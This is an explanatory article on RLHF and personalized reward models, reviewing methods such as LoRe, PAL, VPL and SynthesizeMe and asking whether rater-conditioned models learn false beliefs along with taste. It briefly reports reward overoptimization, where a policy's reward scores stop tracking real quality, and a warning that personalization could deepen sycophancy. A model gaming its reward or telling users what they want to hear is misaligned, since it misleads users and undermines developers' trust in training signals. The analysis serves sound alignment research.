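# Personalized reward models and honesty: can a model learn each rater's taste without learning each rater's errors?

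## Reward models and the raters behind them

A reward model is a program that takes a question and an answer and returns a number scoring how good the answer is. To train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, developers ask people which of two answers is better, fit a reward model to those judgements, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The people who judge the answers are called raters, though another model is often used in their place. The language model being trained is called the policy.

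Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF as one of several stages that follow a model's initial training on internet text. Instruction tuning teaches the model to answer questions. RLHF and related methods then shape style and other qualities that are hard to write down as rules. A newer kind of training rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems.

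Human comparisons are useful where no such check exists. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. There is no answer key for which poem is better, as there is for the question of who is president. Most questions people ask a chatbot fall between these two. A rater who compares two answers about a sleeping pill weighs tone, length, clarity and accuracy together, then records a single choice. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives, and all of the answers may be wrong.

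### From comparisons to scores

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model that already follows instructions and add a small final layer that outputs a single number. They then need a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B when their rewards are r(A) and r(B):

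P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose someone asks how to sleep better. Answer A, which is short and warm, has a reward of 1.2, and answer B, a long formatted list, has a reward of 0.2. The formula puts the probability that a rater picks A at 0.73. This probability depends only on the gap between the rewards, here 1.0, so adding 100 to both would not change it. A gap of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

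Training reverses this calculation, inferring scores from choices. For each comparison, the developer computes a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. When A scores 1 point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average loss over the dataset. If 73 of 100 raters pick A, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by the logarithm of 73/27, which is almost exactly 1.

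### From scores to a policy

The policy then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked, this goes wrong because the reward model only approximates what raters want, and it is reliable only on answers similar to those they judged. In an experiment at Anthropic that Lambert describes, researchers split a preference dataset in half and fitted one reward model to each half. They then trained a policy to score well on the first model. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the policy's score on that model no longer came with gains on the second.

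The usual defence is a penalty for moving far from the starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model. The number β sets the strength of this KL penalty. The best policy under the objective has a simple form:

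new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

If the starting model in the sleep example gives answer A 20 per cent of the time and answer B 80 per cent, training with β at 1 raises A's share to 40 per cent. With β at 0.5 the share reaches 65 per cent, and with β at 0.1 it passes 99.9 per cent. A weak penalty therefore makes the model almost always give an answer that raters only modestly prefer.

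Rafailov and colleagues use this formula to train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method still assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and still merges everyone's judgements into one policy.

### What pooling does when raters disagree

The 73 to 27 split in the example could have arisen in two ways. Each of the hundred raters might waver, choosing the short answer about three times in four, or 73 raters might firmly want the short answer while the other 27 firmly want the list. A pooled reward model learns the same scores in both cases because its input doesn't identify the rater.

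Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's judgement but is not an input to the reward model. Examples are the rater's identity, the criterion the rater applied, and a lapse of attention. The paper's main theorem is that, without this context, the pooled model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule in which a candidate earns points for every rival that a voter ranks lower.

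The proof uses a condition that holds where the loss is lowest: ignoring a small stabilizing term, each answer's predicted win rates against the others must sum to the same total as its observed win rates. An answer with a higher total therefore needs a higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer. Real reward models fall short of the last condition in particular, and the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats the resulting failures as a separate problem.

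Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the result with a company that trains an assistant for students applying to college. The company asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users, say 80 per cent, come from high-income families and would rather read something else. So the information loses four out of five comparisons, and its reward ends up 1.39 below that of the alternative.

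To use invented values, a high-income student might lose one unit by reading an irrelevant paragraph, and a low-income student might gain ten by learning how to pay for college. Including the paragraph would then be worth an average of 1.2 units per student. The comparisons cannot show this because each one records which answer a rater preferred, but not by how much. Optimization then makes things worse for the minority. If the starting model mentioned the grant half the time, training with β at 0.5 would cut that to about 6 per cent, although 20 per cent of users wanted it.

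It would be natural to conclude that pooling is majority rule, but the same paper has a counterexample with three answers.

| Answer | Value to raters | Average value | Share of comparisons won | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 60% of raters, 0 to the rest | 6.0 | 60% against B, 60% against C | 0.57 |
| B | 3 to 90% of raters, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 40% against A, 90% against C | 0.60 |
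| C | 2 to everyone | 2.0 | 40% against A, 10% against B | 0.33 |

Answer A has the highest average value and wins a majority against each rival, but B still ranks first because it beats C almost every time. An and Du (2026), in their review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, suggest that this tendency to favor broadly acceptable answers may be one reason why chatbots can feel like "the safe average". They predict this from the theory and do not measure it.

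Pooling can average out individual raters' random errors. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if the disagreement is independent noise with the same spread for every answer, the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average value. Problems arise when disagreement is systematic, so that some answers divide people and others do not.

A better algorithm using the same comparisons would not fix this. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the other half. B is better on average. If those values were 1 and −3 instead, B would be worse on average, but the raters would make the same choices. No method that uses only the choices can distinguish the two populations. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) finds a similar limit even when each rater chooses with Bradley–Terry noise, where the odds of a choice give some information about how strong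 the preference is.

The paper on hidden context includes a test on language models. The researchers used comparisons from Anthropic in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite criterion so that the question would not reveal which criterion was used. They then measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The model fitted to helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer 52 per cent of the time, the model fitted to harmlessness labels 4 per cent, and the model fitted to the pooled labels 25 per cent.

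To address this, Siththaranjan and colleagues had the reward model output a spread of possible scores for each answer. Judging answers by the low end of that spread brought the rate down to 13 per cent in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. The relabelling made this hidden context unusually stark, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary data. A wide spread is also only a sign that people disagree about an answer; it doesn't identify who holds which view.

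The analogy with voting has limits. An and Du, drawing on work by Dai and Fleisig, note that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce endless answers and changes as the feedback comes in. Theorems about elections can therefore suggest problems to look for in reward models, but they may not predict what will happen.

### Three forms of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment is the aim of making AI systems serve people whose values and preferences differ. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue that fitting a model to the average preference treats human variation as noise, although it is part of what the model should learn. They define three forms a pluralistic model could take.

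An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. If asked whether a city should ban cars from its centre, it would set out each serious position. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political science term for the ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish reasonable answers from correct ones, which can be conclusively proved or which people of all backgrounds overwhelmingly agree on. They warn that defining the window badly produces false balance.

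Steerable pluralism means that the model can answer from a chosen perspective, such as a school of ethics, a culture or one person's values. Someone has to decide which perspectives are acceptable, and a label that is too broad can stereotype the people it describes.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a given population would, which is useful for simulating survey responses. Current alignment training seems to make models worse at this. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers with survey answers from the United States, using a distance that is zero when the two distributions match. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the distance was 0.37 before alignment training and 0.53 after it. The distance also increased for nearly every other model they tested.

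Personalized reward models support the steerable form, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies them under it. They are a type of rater-conditioned reward model, which takes information about the rater or the rater's group as an input. In the college example, a reward model given each student's family income could score the grant information high for students who need it and low for the rest.

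This scheme is an awkward fit for facts. Matching a population's spread of views is the wrong goal for factual questions. Rafailov and colleagues remark that if half of all people believe a misconception, nobody wants a model that asserts it in half its answers. A well-drawn Overton window would exclude the misconception, but steering has no such safeguard built in. Sorensen and colleagues require a steered response to be consistent with the chosen attribute or follow from it, but they don't require it to be correct. They do say that developers may need to rule out some attributes, and give hate speech as an example.

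Suppose one rater likes short answers and another believes that vaccines cause autism. The data records only which answers each of them chose. If most raters like longer answers and know the truth about vaccines, a reward model trained on everyone's pooled choices will tend to favor long, accurate answers. That overrides the first rater's harmless preference, but it also prevents the second from teaching the model a falsehood. A reward model that takes the rater's identity into account can score short answers highly for the first rater. The question is whether it can do so without also learning to score the false answer highly for the second.

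## How a reward model is made to depend on the rater

Whether a reward model can learn a rater's taste without the rater's errors depends partly on how it receives information about the rater. The most direct approach would be to fit a separate reward model to each person, but one person rarely supplies enough comparisons. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) had an average of fewer than four training examples per user from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries gave feedback on conversations with 21 language models.

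Developers split the reward model into two parts. A large shared part, fitted to everyone's choices, turns a question and an answer into numbers. A small personal part determines how those numbers affect the reward for one user. The personal part may be a short list of numbers, called a user vector, or a piece of text, called a user profile.

Knowing the rater helps only if people differ in stable ways. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, show this with a game. A player chooses between two answers and wins if a randomly drawn user prefers the chosen one. A player who must choose before meeting the user does best by always picking the majority's favorite. The chance of winning stays the same or rises if the player meets the user first.

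In the sleep example, if every rater wavers, the player wins 73 per cent of the time whether or not they meet the user first. If the raters' preferences are firm, a player who meets the user first wins every time.

### A weighted mix of shared scores

The simplest kind of user vector comes from recommender systems. A film recommender works from a table of ratings with a row for each user and a column for each film, most of it blank. If a few underlying tastes explain most of the ratings, every row is roughly a weighted mix of the same few patterns, and the table is called low-rank. The recommender can learn the patterns from all users and then needs only a few weights for each user.

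Bose and colleagues carry this over to language models. The columns would now be every possible pair of question and answer, far too many to list, so a function computes the entries from the text. The reward for user u is

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

Here x is the question and y is the answer. The embedding e(x, y) is a list of numbers (4,096 in the LoRe experiments) that an existing reward model computes just before its final layer. The matrix V condenses this list into a few scores shared by all users, and the user vector w_u contains the weight each score gets for user u. In LoRe, the weights are never negative and add to 1.

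Suppose V gives each answer to the sleep question two shared scores, one that is high for brief, friendly answers and one that is high for thorough answers. Ana's weights on these scores are 0.8 and 0.2, and Ben's are 0.2 and 0.8.

| Answer | Brief and friendly | Thorough | Reward for Ana | Reward for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, short and warm | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| B, long list | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

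Ana's reward for A is 0.8 higher than her reward for the other answer, which gives a 69 per cent chance that she picks A. Ben's reward for A is 1.3 lower, so he picks it only 21 per cent of the time. In data from equal numbers of raters like Ana and Ben, A would win 45 per cent of comparisons, and a pooled model fitted to that data would give the two answers nearly equal scores.

Training fits V and all the user vectors together by minimizing the same Bradley–Terry loss as before. A real V contains whatever directions best separate chosen answers from rejected ones. Training doesn't specify what the shared scores should mean, and the names in the table are only there to help the reader. If raters differ in their beliefs as well as in how they like to be addressed, a direction that tracks those beliefs can also lower the loss.

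When a new user arrives, the developer freezes V and fits only the user vector. This is ordinary logistic regression with a few unknowns, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a local optimum. Barreto and colleagues use the same formula and call the shared scores reward features. They let weights be negative, so a user can dislike a feature. They note that Shenfeld and colleagues proposed the same architecture at about the same time.

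A theorem in their paper bounds the gap between a model's average loss on the training data and its average loss on the whole population. One part of the bound shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons, but another part, which reflects differences between people, shrinks only as the number of raters grows. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is therefore lowest when each comparison comes from a different rater. In practice, each rater has to supply several comparisons so that there is enough data to fit that rater's vector.

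To test the method, Barreto and colleagues created synthetic raters who each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. After seeing ten choices by a new rater, the model predicted about 70 per cent of that rater's other choices. Fitting new weights for each rater to the features of a pooled reward model did no better than the pooled model itself. Features learned without rater identities apparently leave out much of what people disagree about, so the shared part of the model has to be trained with those identities.

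The test suits the method because these synthetic raters score answers by a weighted sum, as the method assumes. LoRe also got its highest scores on artificial users of this kind, which Bose and colleagues built as weighted mixes of ten existing reward models. In the most diverse version, LoRe predicted new users' choices with 93 per cent accuracy, against 86 per cent for a pooled model. On data from real workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, LoRe reached 66.2 per cent for new workers and the pooled model reached 60.0. With 50 per cent more training data, the figures were 66.7 and 64.3.

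A developer can also add features by hand, and Barreto and colleagues suggest safety, helpfulness and factuality. The formula as it stands would then give each user a personal weight on factuality. Someone who often chose false answers could end up with a weight that is near zero or negative. To make accuracy count equally for everyone, the developer would have to use the same factuality weight for all users.

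### Distance from an ideal answer

In a weighted sum, more of a quality the user likes is always better, unless one of the shared scores happens to peak at the right amount. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the ideal point model, which Coombs proposed in 1950 to describe human preferences and which directly represents how much of a quality each user wants. It gives each user an ideal point in a space of possible answers and assumes the user prefers whichever answer is nearer to that point.

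PAL stands for "pluralistic alignment". It learns a function f that places each question and answer in the space, along with a small set of prototype points p₁ to p_K that all users share. A user's ideal point is a weighted mix of the prototypes, again with weights that are never negative and add up to 1:

a_u = w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K

r_u(x, y) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a_u)‖²

The reward is highest at the ideal point and falls with the square of the distance from it. The published formula has no minus sign, so its "reward" is lower for better answers, as *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024, preprint) explains in a footnote.

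In a simple case, length is the only dimension, with one prototype at 100 words and another at 500. A user with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 has an ideal length of 200 words, and so prefers an answer of 250 words to one of 100, and either to one of 600. A reward that only rose or only fell with length could not produce that order.

A second version of PAL lets the ideal depend on the question, since the same person may want a one-line answer about a train time and two pages about a diagnosis. It compares directions in the space instead of distances. Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of the low-rank formula.

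The 2025 paper tests PAL on a version of the Reddit data in which most raters prefer longer summaries and the rest prefer shorter ones. With two prototypes, accuracy was 93 per cent for users in the training data and 92 per cent for new users who had each supplied ten comparisons. A personalized form of direct preference optimization scored 91 per cent for the training users but only 55 per cent for the new ones. The task is easy because every choice depends only on length, so a few comparisons are enough to show which length a new user prefers.

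### Inferring the user vector from past choices

LoRe and PAL run a small optimization for each new user. Variational preference learning (VPL) replaces that step with a second trained network, which *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) calls the encoder. The encoder reads a few of a user's labelled pairs and outputs a probability distribution over the user vector, z. Each labelled pair consists of two answers and a record of which one the user chose. The distribution is a bell curve in several dimensions. Its centre is the best guess about the user, and its width shows how uncertain that guess is.

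In the language-model version, a pretrained model first converts each answer into an embedding. The encoder turns each labelled pair into a list of numbers, then combines the lists through an attention layer with learned weights to produce a distribution over z. The system draws a z from this distribution, joins it to the embedding of a new answer s, and passes both through a small network that outputs the reward r(s, z). The Bradley–Terry formula uses these rewards to give the probability that the rater chooses one answer over another.

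To fit this model exactly, the developer would have to average over every possible z, which is too much to compute. VPL instead maximizes a quantity that is never larger than the true log-likelihood:

average of log P(observed choice | z) − KL(q(z | user's pairs) ‖ p(z))

The first term is an average over values of z drawn from q, the encoder's output, and it is high when the inferred z predicts the user's choices well. The second term is a KL divergence, which RLHF also uses to limit a policy's drift. Here it measures how far the encoder's distribution for one user differs from p(z), a prior shared by all users.

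If the prior is a one-dimensional standard normal distribution, placing a user at 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 carries a penalty of 2.3 units of log-likelihood. Training therefore places a user that far out only if doing so raises the log-likelihood of the predictions by more than 2.3. The penalty discourages the encoder from giving every user an isolated code and keeps the space between known users filled in, so the reward model can produce sensible scores for a new user placed there.

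To check that the encoder can tell people apart, Poddar and colleagues built a dataset called Pets, in which two artificial users rank four kinds of animal. The users agree about the best and the worst but disagree about the two in between. On the pairs they disagree about, a pooled reward model was right 63.27 per cent of the time, the spread-of-scores method of Siththaranjan and colleagues was right 71 per cent of the time, and VPL was right 100 per cent of the time after seeing between one and four other choices by the same user. The pooled model scored 95 per cent on the full dataset, which includes the pairs the users agree about, so an average over all comparisons can hide a failure on the pairs people disagree about.

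In Pets, the encoder only has to learn which of two people is answering. Real users are less consistent, so Poddar and colleagues also flipped some of the choices given to the encoder. VPL still beat the earlier methods when a quarter of the choices were wrong. When half were wrong, and so carried no information, it performed like the pooled model.

The width of the encoder's distribution can also guide which questions to ask a new user. In Pets, both users have the same favorite animal, so asking about it would not tell them apart, but a single question about the middle pair would. VPL chooses the set of comparisons expected to give the most information about z. In simulated control tasks, this reached the same performance with half as many questions.

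Differences in reward scale can also cause problems when one policy has to serve many users. If a user's choices are perfectly consistent, widening the gap between the rewards always lowers the loss, so the data don't determine how large the rewards should be. Poddar and colleagues found that different values of z produced rewards on vastly different scales. Training a single policy on all of them can then favor the users with the largest rewards.

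The fix replaces each reward with the average probability that the answer beats the other answers in the data, given z. This is the Borda count again, calculated for one user instead of the whole crowd. Suppose one user's rewards for three answers are 20, 10 and 0, and another's are 2, 1 and 0. The rescaled rewards are about 1, 0.5 and 0 for the first user and 0.81, 0.5 and 0.19 for the second, so a tenfold difference in range shrinks to less than twofold. In a simulated maze, policies trained on the rescaled rewards reached the user's preferred goal more often.

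### Better starting points and measures of doubt

Work published in 2026 mostly keeps the weighted sum and changes how the weights are found. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that fitting a user's weights from scratch to a handful of comparisons leads to overfitting, where the model matches those few choices but predicts the user's other choices badly. Its method, meta reward modeling, searches for starting weights w₀ from which a few training steps lead to good weights for almost any user.

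It does this with two nested loops. The method splits each training user's comparisons into a support set and a query set. The inner loop adapts the weights to one user by following the slope of the loss on the support set:

w_u = w₀ − α × (slope of user u's support loss at w₀)

The outer loop measures how well the adapted weights predict the query set, then adjusts w₀ and the shared scores so that the next round of adaptation will work better. It does not measure how well w₀ predicts any rater's preferences before adaptation.

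In the sleep example, a single choice can change the prediction substantially. Starting weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the long list a 56 per cent chance of winning. If a new user picks the list, one inner step with α at 0.5 moves the weights to about 0.17 and 0.94, which raises the predicted chance that this user will pick the list to 83 per cent.

Cai and colleagues also give extra influence in the outer loop to users whose choices the adapted model predicts badly, so that the majority doesn't determine the starting point. But a user can be hard to predict because of unusual taste, careless rating, or a false belief that few others share. The loss doesn't distinguish between these causes, so the method gives all three kinds of user the same extra influence.

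VPL can also fail when each user supplies too little data, because the encoder may then output nearly the same distribution for everyone, which turns the model back into a pooled one. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) combines the encoder with LoRe's weighted sum to avoid this. Its encoder produces one bell curve for each labelled pair and merges them, giving more weight to the narrower ones. If one curve has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, the merged curve has a mean of 1.4 and a variance of 0.8.

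Each shared score has its own bell curve, which the model learns from all users. The model weights each score by how closely its curve matches the user's in centre and width. New users therefore benefit from patterns in the rest of the population, and the model computes their weights in one pass without fitting.

Training also moves a prediction closer to 50 per cent when the shared scores disagree. If μ is the weighted average gap between two answers and σ² is the variance of that gap across the scores, training computes the probability from μ / √(1 + πσ²/8) instead of μ. For Ana, one score favors answer A by 1.5 and the other favors B by 2, so her predicted chance of picking A falls from 69 to 65 per cent. All of this measures doubt about what a user prefers and doesn't indicate whether an answer is correct.

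### Describing the rater in words

A reward model built on a language model can also take a written profile of the rater as input. The simplest profile is a label such as an age group, a country or a political affiliation. Developers can instead train a separate reward model for each group. Bose and colleagues object that such categories are coarse and do not match many people's preferences.

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, tested how much users' demographic details help Llama models predict which answers PRISM users had chosen. The details raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model from 51.7 to 55.0 per cent. They made no real difference to a 70-billion-parameter model, which scored 54.4 per cent without them and 53.9 per cent with them.

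SynthesizeMe writes a profile of each user from their past choices. A language model looks at past comparisons, predicts which answer the user preferred in each, and generates an explanation. The method discards the explanations that came with wrong predictions. It repeats this on ten random subsets and keeps the explanations that best predict choices it has set aside. The language model then condenses them into a short description of the user, called a persona. Using the persona as context, the method selects the past choices that work best as examples. The persona and the examples go into the prompt of the model that judges new answers.

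The explanations are needed because a choice between two answers does not show whether content or presentation decided it, a problem Ryan and colleagues call preference attribution. Someone who picks a short answer saying that vaccines cause autism may like its brevity, its conclusion or both. Testing each explanation against other choices helps only if the explanations predict different picks in some of them, as when the rater chooses between a short true answer and a long false one.

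The resulting personas partly reflect the individual, though much of their content would fit other people too. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model. Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to compare these statements with the personas written by the largest Llama model. The model rated 56 per cent of pairs from the same participant as a strong match, compared with 46 to 47 per cent of random pairs.

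On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots, the persona and examples raised the largest model's accuracy as a judge from 56.7 to 62.0 per cent. A pooled reward model fine-tuned on data from the site reached 71.5 per cent without any information about the user. Adding personas and examples raised that to 72.2 per cent, a gain far smaller than the margin of error of about five points.

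One advantage of a persona is that people can read it. A developer can find and remove a line about a user distrusting vaccines, whereas the same information in a user vector is just a few decimals. Ryan and colleagues recommend this kind of transparency and warn that personalization could make sycophancy worse by teaching a model to tell users what they most want to hear, though they do not measure this effect.

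### From a personal score to a personal answer

A reward model only scores text that already exists. To change what a user reads, the developer has to make the score influence the language model.

One way is to train a single policy that takes the user vector z as an input. During training, the developer draws many values of z from the prior and rewards the policy according to r(s, z) for each. For a real user, the encoder infers z and passes it to the policy. Poddar and colleagues showed that this works in simulated tasks, such as having a robot put a bowl where its user wants it. For language models they measured only the accuracy of the reward, so their results do not show that a chatbot trained this way would adapt well.

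Because each user's reward is a weighted sum of shared scores, a developer can train one policy for each score and mix the policies for each user afterwards, as earlier work cited by Bose and colleagues shows. Under a KL penalty, the best policy for a score gives each response a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(score / β). To mix the policies, the developer raises each one's probabilities to the power of the user's weight for that score, multiplies them together, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the weights also add up to 1, this gives exactly the policy that training on that user's own reward would have produced.

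In the sleep example, the starting model gives answer A 20 per cent of the time. With β at 1, Ana's mixed policy gives it 36 per cent of the time and Ben's gives it 6 per cent. A real system has to mix the policies one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its match is only approximate.

Another option, called best-of-N sampling, leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes N answers to the same question, the personalized reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Barreto and colleagues tried this with up to 40 answers per question from two versions of Google's Gemma 2. Their synthetic raters preferred the personalized model's pick to the pooled model's, and the advantage grew with N. Because the reward model can only choose among the answers already written, if all 40 are accurate, the chosen one will be too, whatever the user believes.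 The drawback is the time and cost of writing so many answers, which Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, consider too high for personalized text generation.

Rezk and colleagues focus on a cheaper method, reward-guided decoding, which applies the reward while the answer is being written. At each step, the system takes the most likely next tokens and gives each token v a combined score:

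log π(v | text so far) + λ × r_u(v | text so far)

Here π is the language model's probability and λ sets the strength of the guidance. The system adds the token with the highest score and repeats. Suppose an answer could begin with "Try", which has a probability of 0.5 and a reward of 0.2, or with "1.", which has a probability of 0.3 and a reward of 1.0. With λ at 0, the answer starts with "Try". With λ at 1, the scores are −0.49 and −0.20, so the answer starts with "1." and probably becomes a list. The weakness of this approach is that it scores fragments with reward models, most of which are trained on complete answers.

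### Accurate ranking does not ensure better text

Researchers usually judge a personalized reward model by ranking accuracy, the share of a user's held-out comparisons that it predicts correctly. Rezk and colleagues asked whether models that rank well also guide generation well. They trained a range of published methods on the same data and first measured what they call policy accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the full decoding score, which combines the language model's probabilities with the reward, is higher for the user's chosen answer than for the rejected one.

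The table gives some of their results for the Reddit summaries, with guidance applied to a language model of 1.7 billion parameters.

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy (%) | Policy accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6 | 81.0 |
| Small separate network per user | 76.8 | 55.1 |
| Pooled | 73.7 | 60.3 |
| VPL | 68.7 | 60.7 |
| None | – | 64.6 |

LoRe does well at both ranking answers and guiding the language model. The separate networks rank answers better than VPL but guide the language model worse. Every reward model in the table except LoRe makes the language model less accurate than it is without guidance. PAL has the highest ranking accuracy, at 87.0 per cent, but cannot be used for this kind of decoding.

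Rezk and colleagues compared the order of methods by ranking accuracy with their order by policy accuracy, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. They found τ between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. Without ties, a τ of 0.08 means that the method with higher ranking accuracy also has higher policy accuracy in 54% of pairs. Only eight methods have both scores on this dataset, so the exact values are uncertain.

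Policy accuracy is still measured on existing answers. To test newly generated text, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, in which a model reads a research paper's abstract and writes a title as the paper's author would. The author's real title is the chosen answer, and the real title of a similar paper is the rejected one. The researchers used ROUGE-1, a standard overlap score, to measure how many words the generated title shared with the real one.

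LoRe ranked titles with 65.6 per cent accuracy, and the pooled reward model with 85.0 per cent. When each guided a 7-billion-parameter model, the overlap score was 45.97 with LoRe and 45.96 with the pooled model, compared with 45.46 without guidance. Across methods, the correlation (τ) between ranking accuracy and overlap was slightly negative at every model size, from −0.11 to −0.15.

A weaker evaluation could have missed this. When the researchers used the pooled reward model to judge the titles it had guided, those titles beat the unguided ones in 99.9 per cent of cases, but their overlap with real titles had risen by only half a point. Decoding had found text that the reward model scored highly but that was little closer to what the author would write.

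The near-identical overlap scores suggest that the guidance barely changed the titles. If so, the experiment was more a test of this form of decoding than of the reward models. A reward model can also often pick the right title from the abstract alone, so ranking accuracy on Pref-LaMP is a poor measure of personalization. The study did not test best-of-N sampling or trained policies, where the reward model scores whole answers.

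Rezk and colleagues tested a much simpler method that uses no reward model. They put examples of the user's past choices, selected for relevance to the task, into the language model's prompt. With the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the overlap score to 48.90, about three points above the best reward-guided result. With models of 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, it did no better than the best of the reward models.

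Barreto and colleagues had found the opposite. When they gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten choices by a synthetic rater, both models predicted that rater's other choices no better than chance. The difference may lie in the tasks, since an author's earlier titles are direct examples of the style to copy, whereas ten choices give little indication that someone likes adverbs and dislikes synonyms.

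On PRISM, where real people discuss subjects they chose, τ between ranking accuracy and policy accuracy was again low, at 0.17 to 0.29. The pooled reward model also ranked answers better than every personalized one, with 64.5 per cent accuracy on the full test set against 62.7 per cent for the best personalized model. Rezk and colleagues attribute the contrast with earlier claims to released code that does not reproduce published results, missing comparisons with pooled models, and inconsistent choices of dataset. Another possible explanation is that these raters have fewer stable personal preferences than the methods assume.

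## How much of raters' disagreement is personal

Whether personalization can work depends on how much of raters' disagreement is stable from one question to the next. To measure that, researchers need data that identify each rater and include many of that rater's choices.

### Two datasets that identify the rater

Much of the research on personalized reward models uses PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected from English-speaking crowdworkers in late 2023 (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). They asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued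 with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers at each turn.

Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study disagreed a good deal. Even the model that US participants would choose most often from a set of four had only a 45 per cent share of their choices. People who asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, still preferred different answers.

Before the conversations, the raters filled out a survey about what they wanted from a model. They agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness mattered, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed about whether a model should reflect their own values, with ratings spread widely around an average of 54. A personalized reward model would need to preserve this division between the facts raters say they want and the values they differ over. But the raters' survey answers were only weakly related to how they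 explained their choices in conversation.

The researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings. The limit also hides any taste for long or short answers, which is among the easiest for a reward model to learn.

The answers in PRISM are also too alike, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, offering them answers that expressed different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same questions in English, nearly all their answers leaned secular and individualist, a range that covered only 41 per cent of participants' preferences.

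To see how this affects training, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel PRISM as if every rater held one particular value. Models fine-tuned on the original PRISM answers barely moved towards that value, because raters can't show a preference for a kind of answer they aren't offered. The researchers then had one model write four deliberately different answers to each question, and models fine-tuned on those beat the same models before fine-tuning about 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

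The same team used this technique to build Community Alignment, in which people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose one of four answers at each turn.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |

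At least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, so researchers can measure how much raters agree.

### Inconsistency and habits of scoring

Some disagreement is noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports 44 cases in PRISM where one person scored identical answers from the same model to the same question 15 to 90 points apart. The search covered only large gaps, so it doesn't show how common they are.

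Other differences are stable but have nothing to do with which answer is better. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fits a separate conversion from reward to slider score for each PRISM rater j:

score = α_j × reward + β_j

Here β_j is the rater's baseline and α_j is how widely the rater spreads scores. The method pulls both numbers towards the population average, more strongly when a rater has supplied little data. It reduced the typical error in predicting new scores from 25.5 points to 23.3, so raters have lasting scoring habits.

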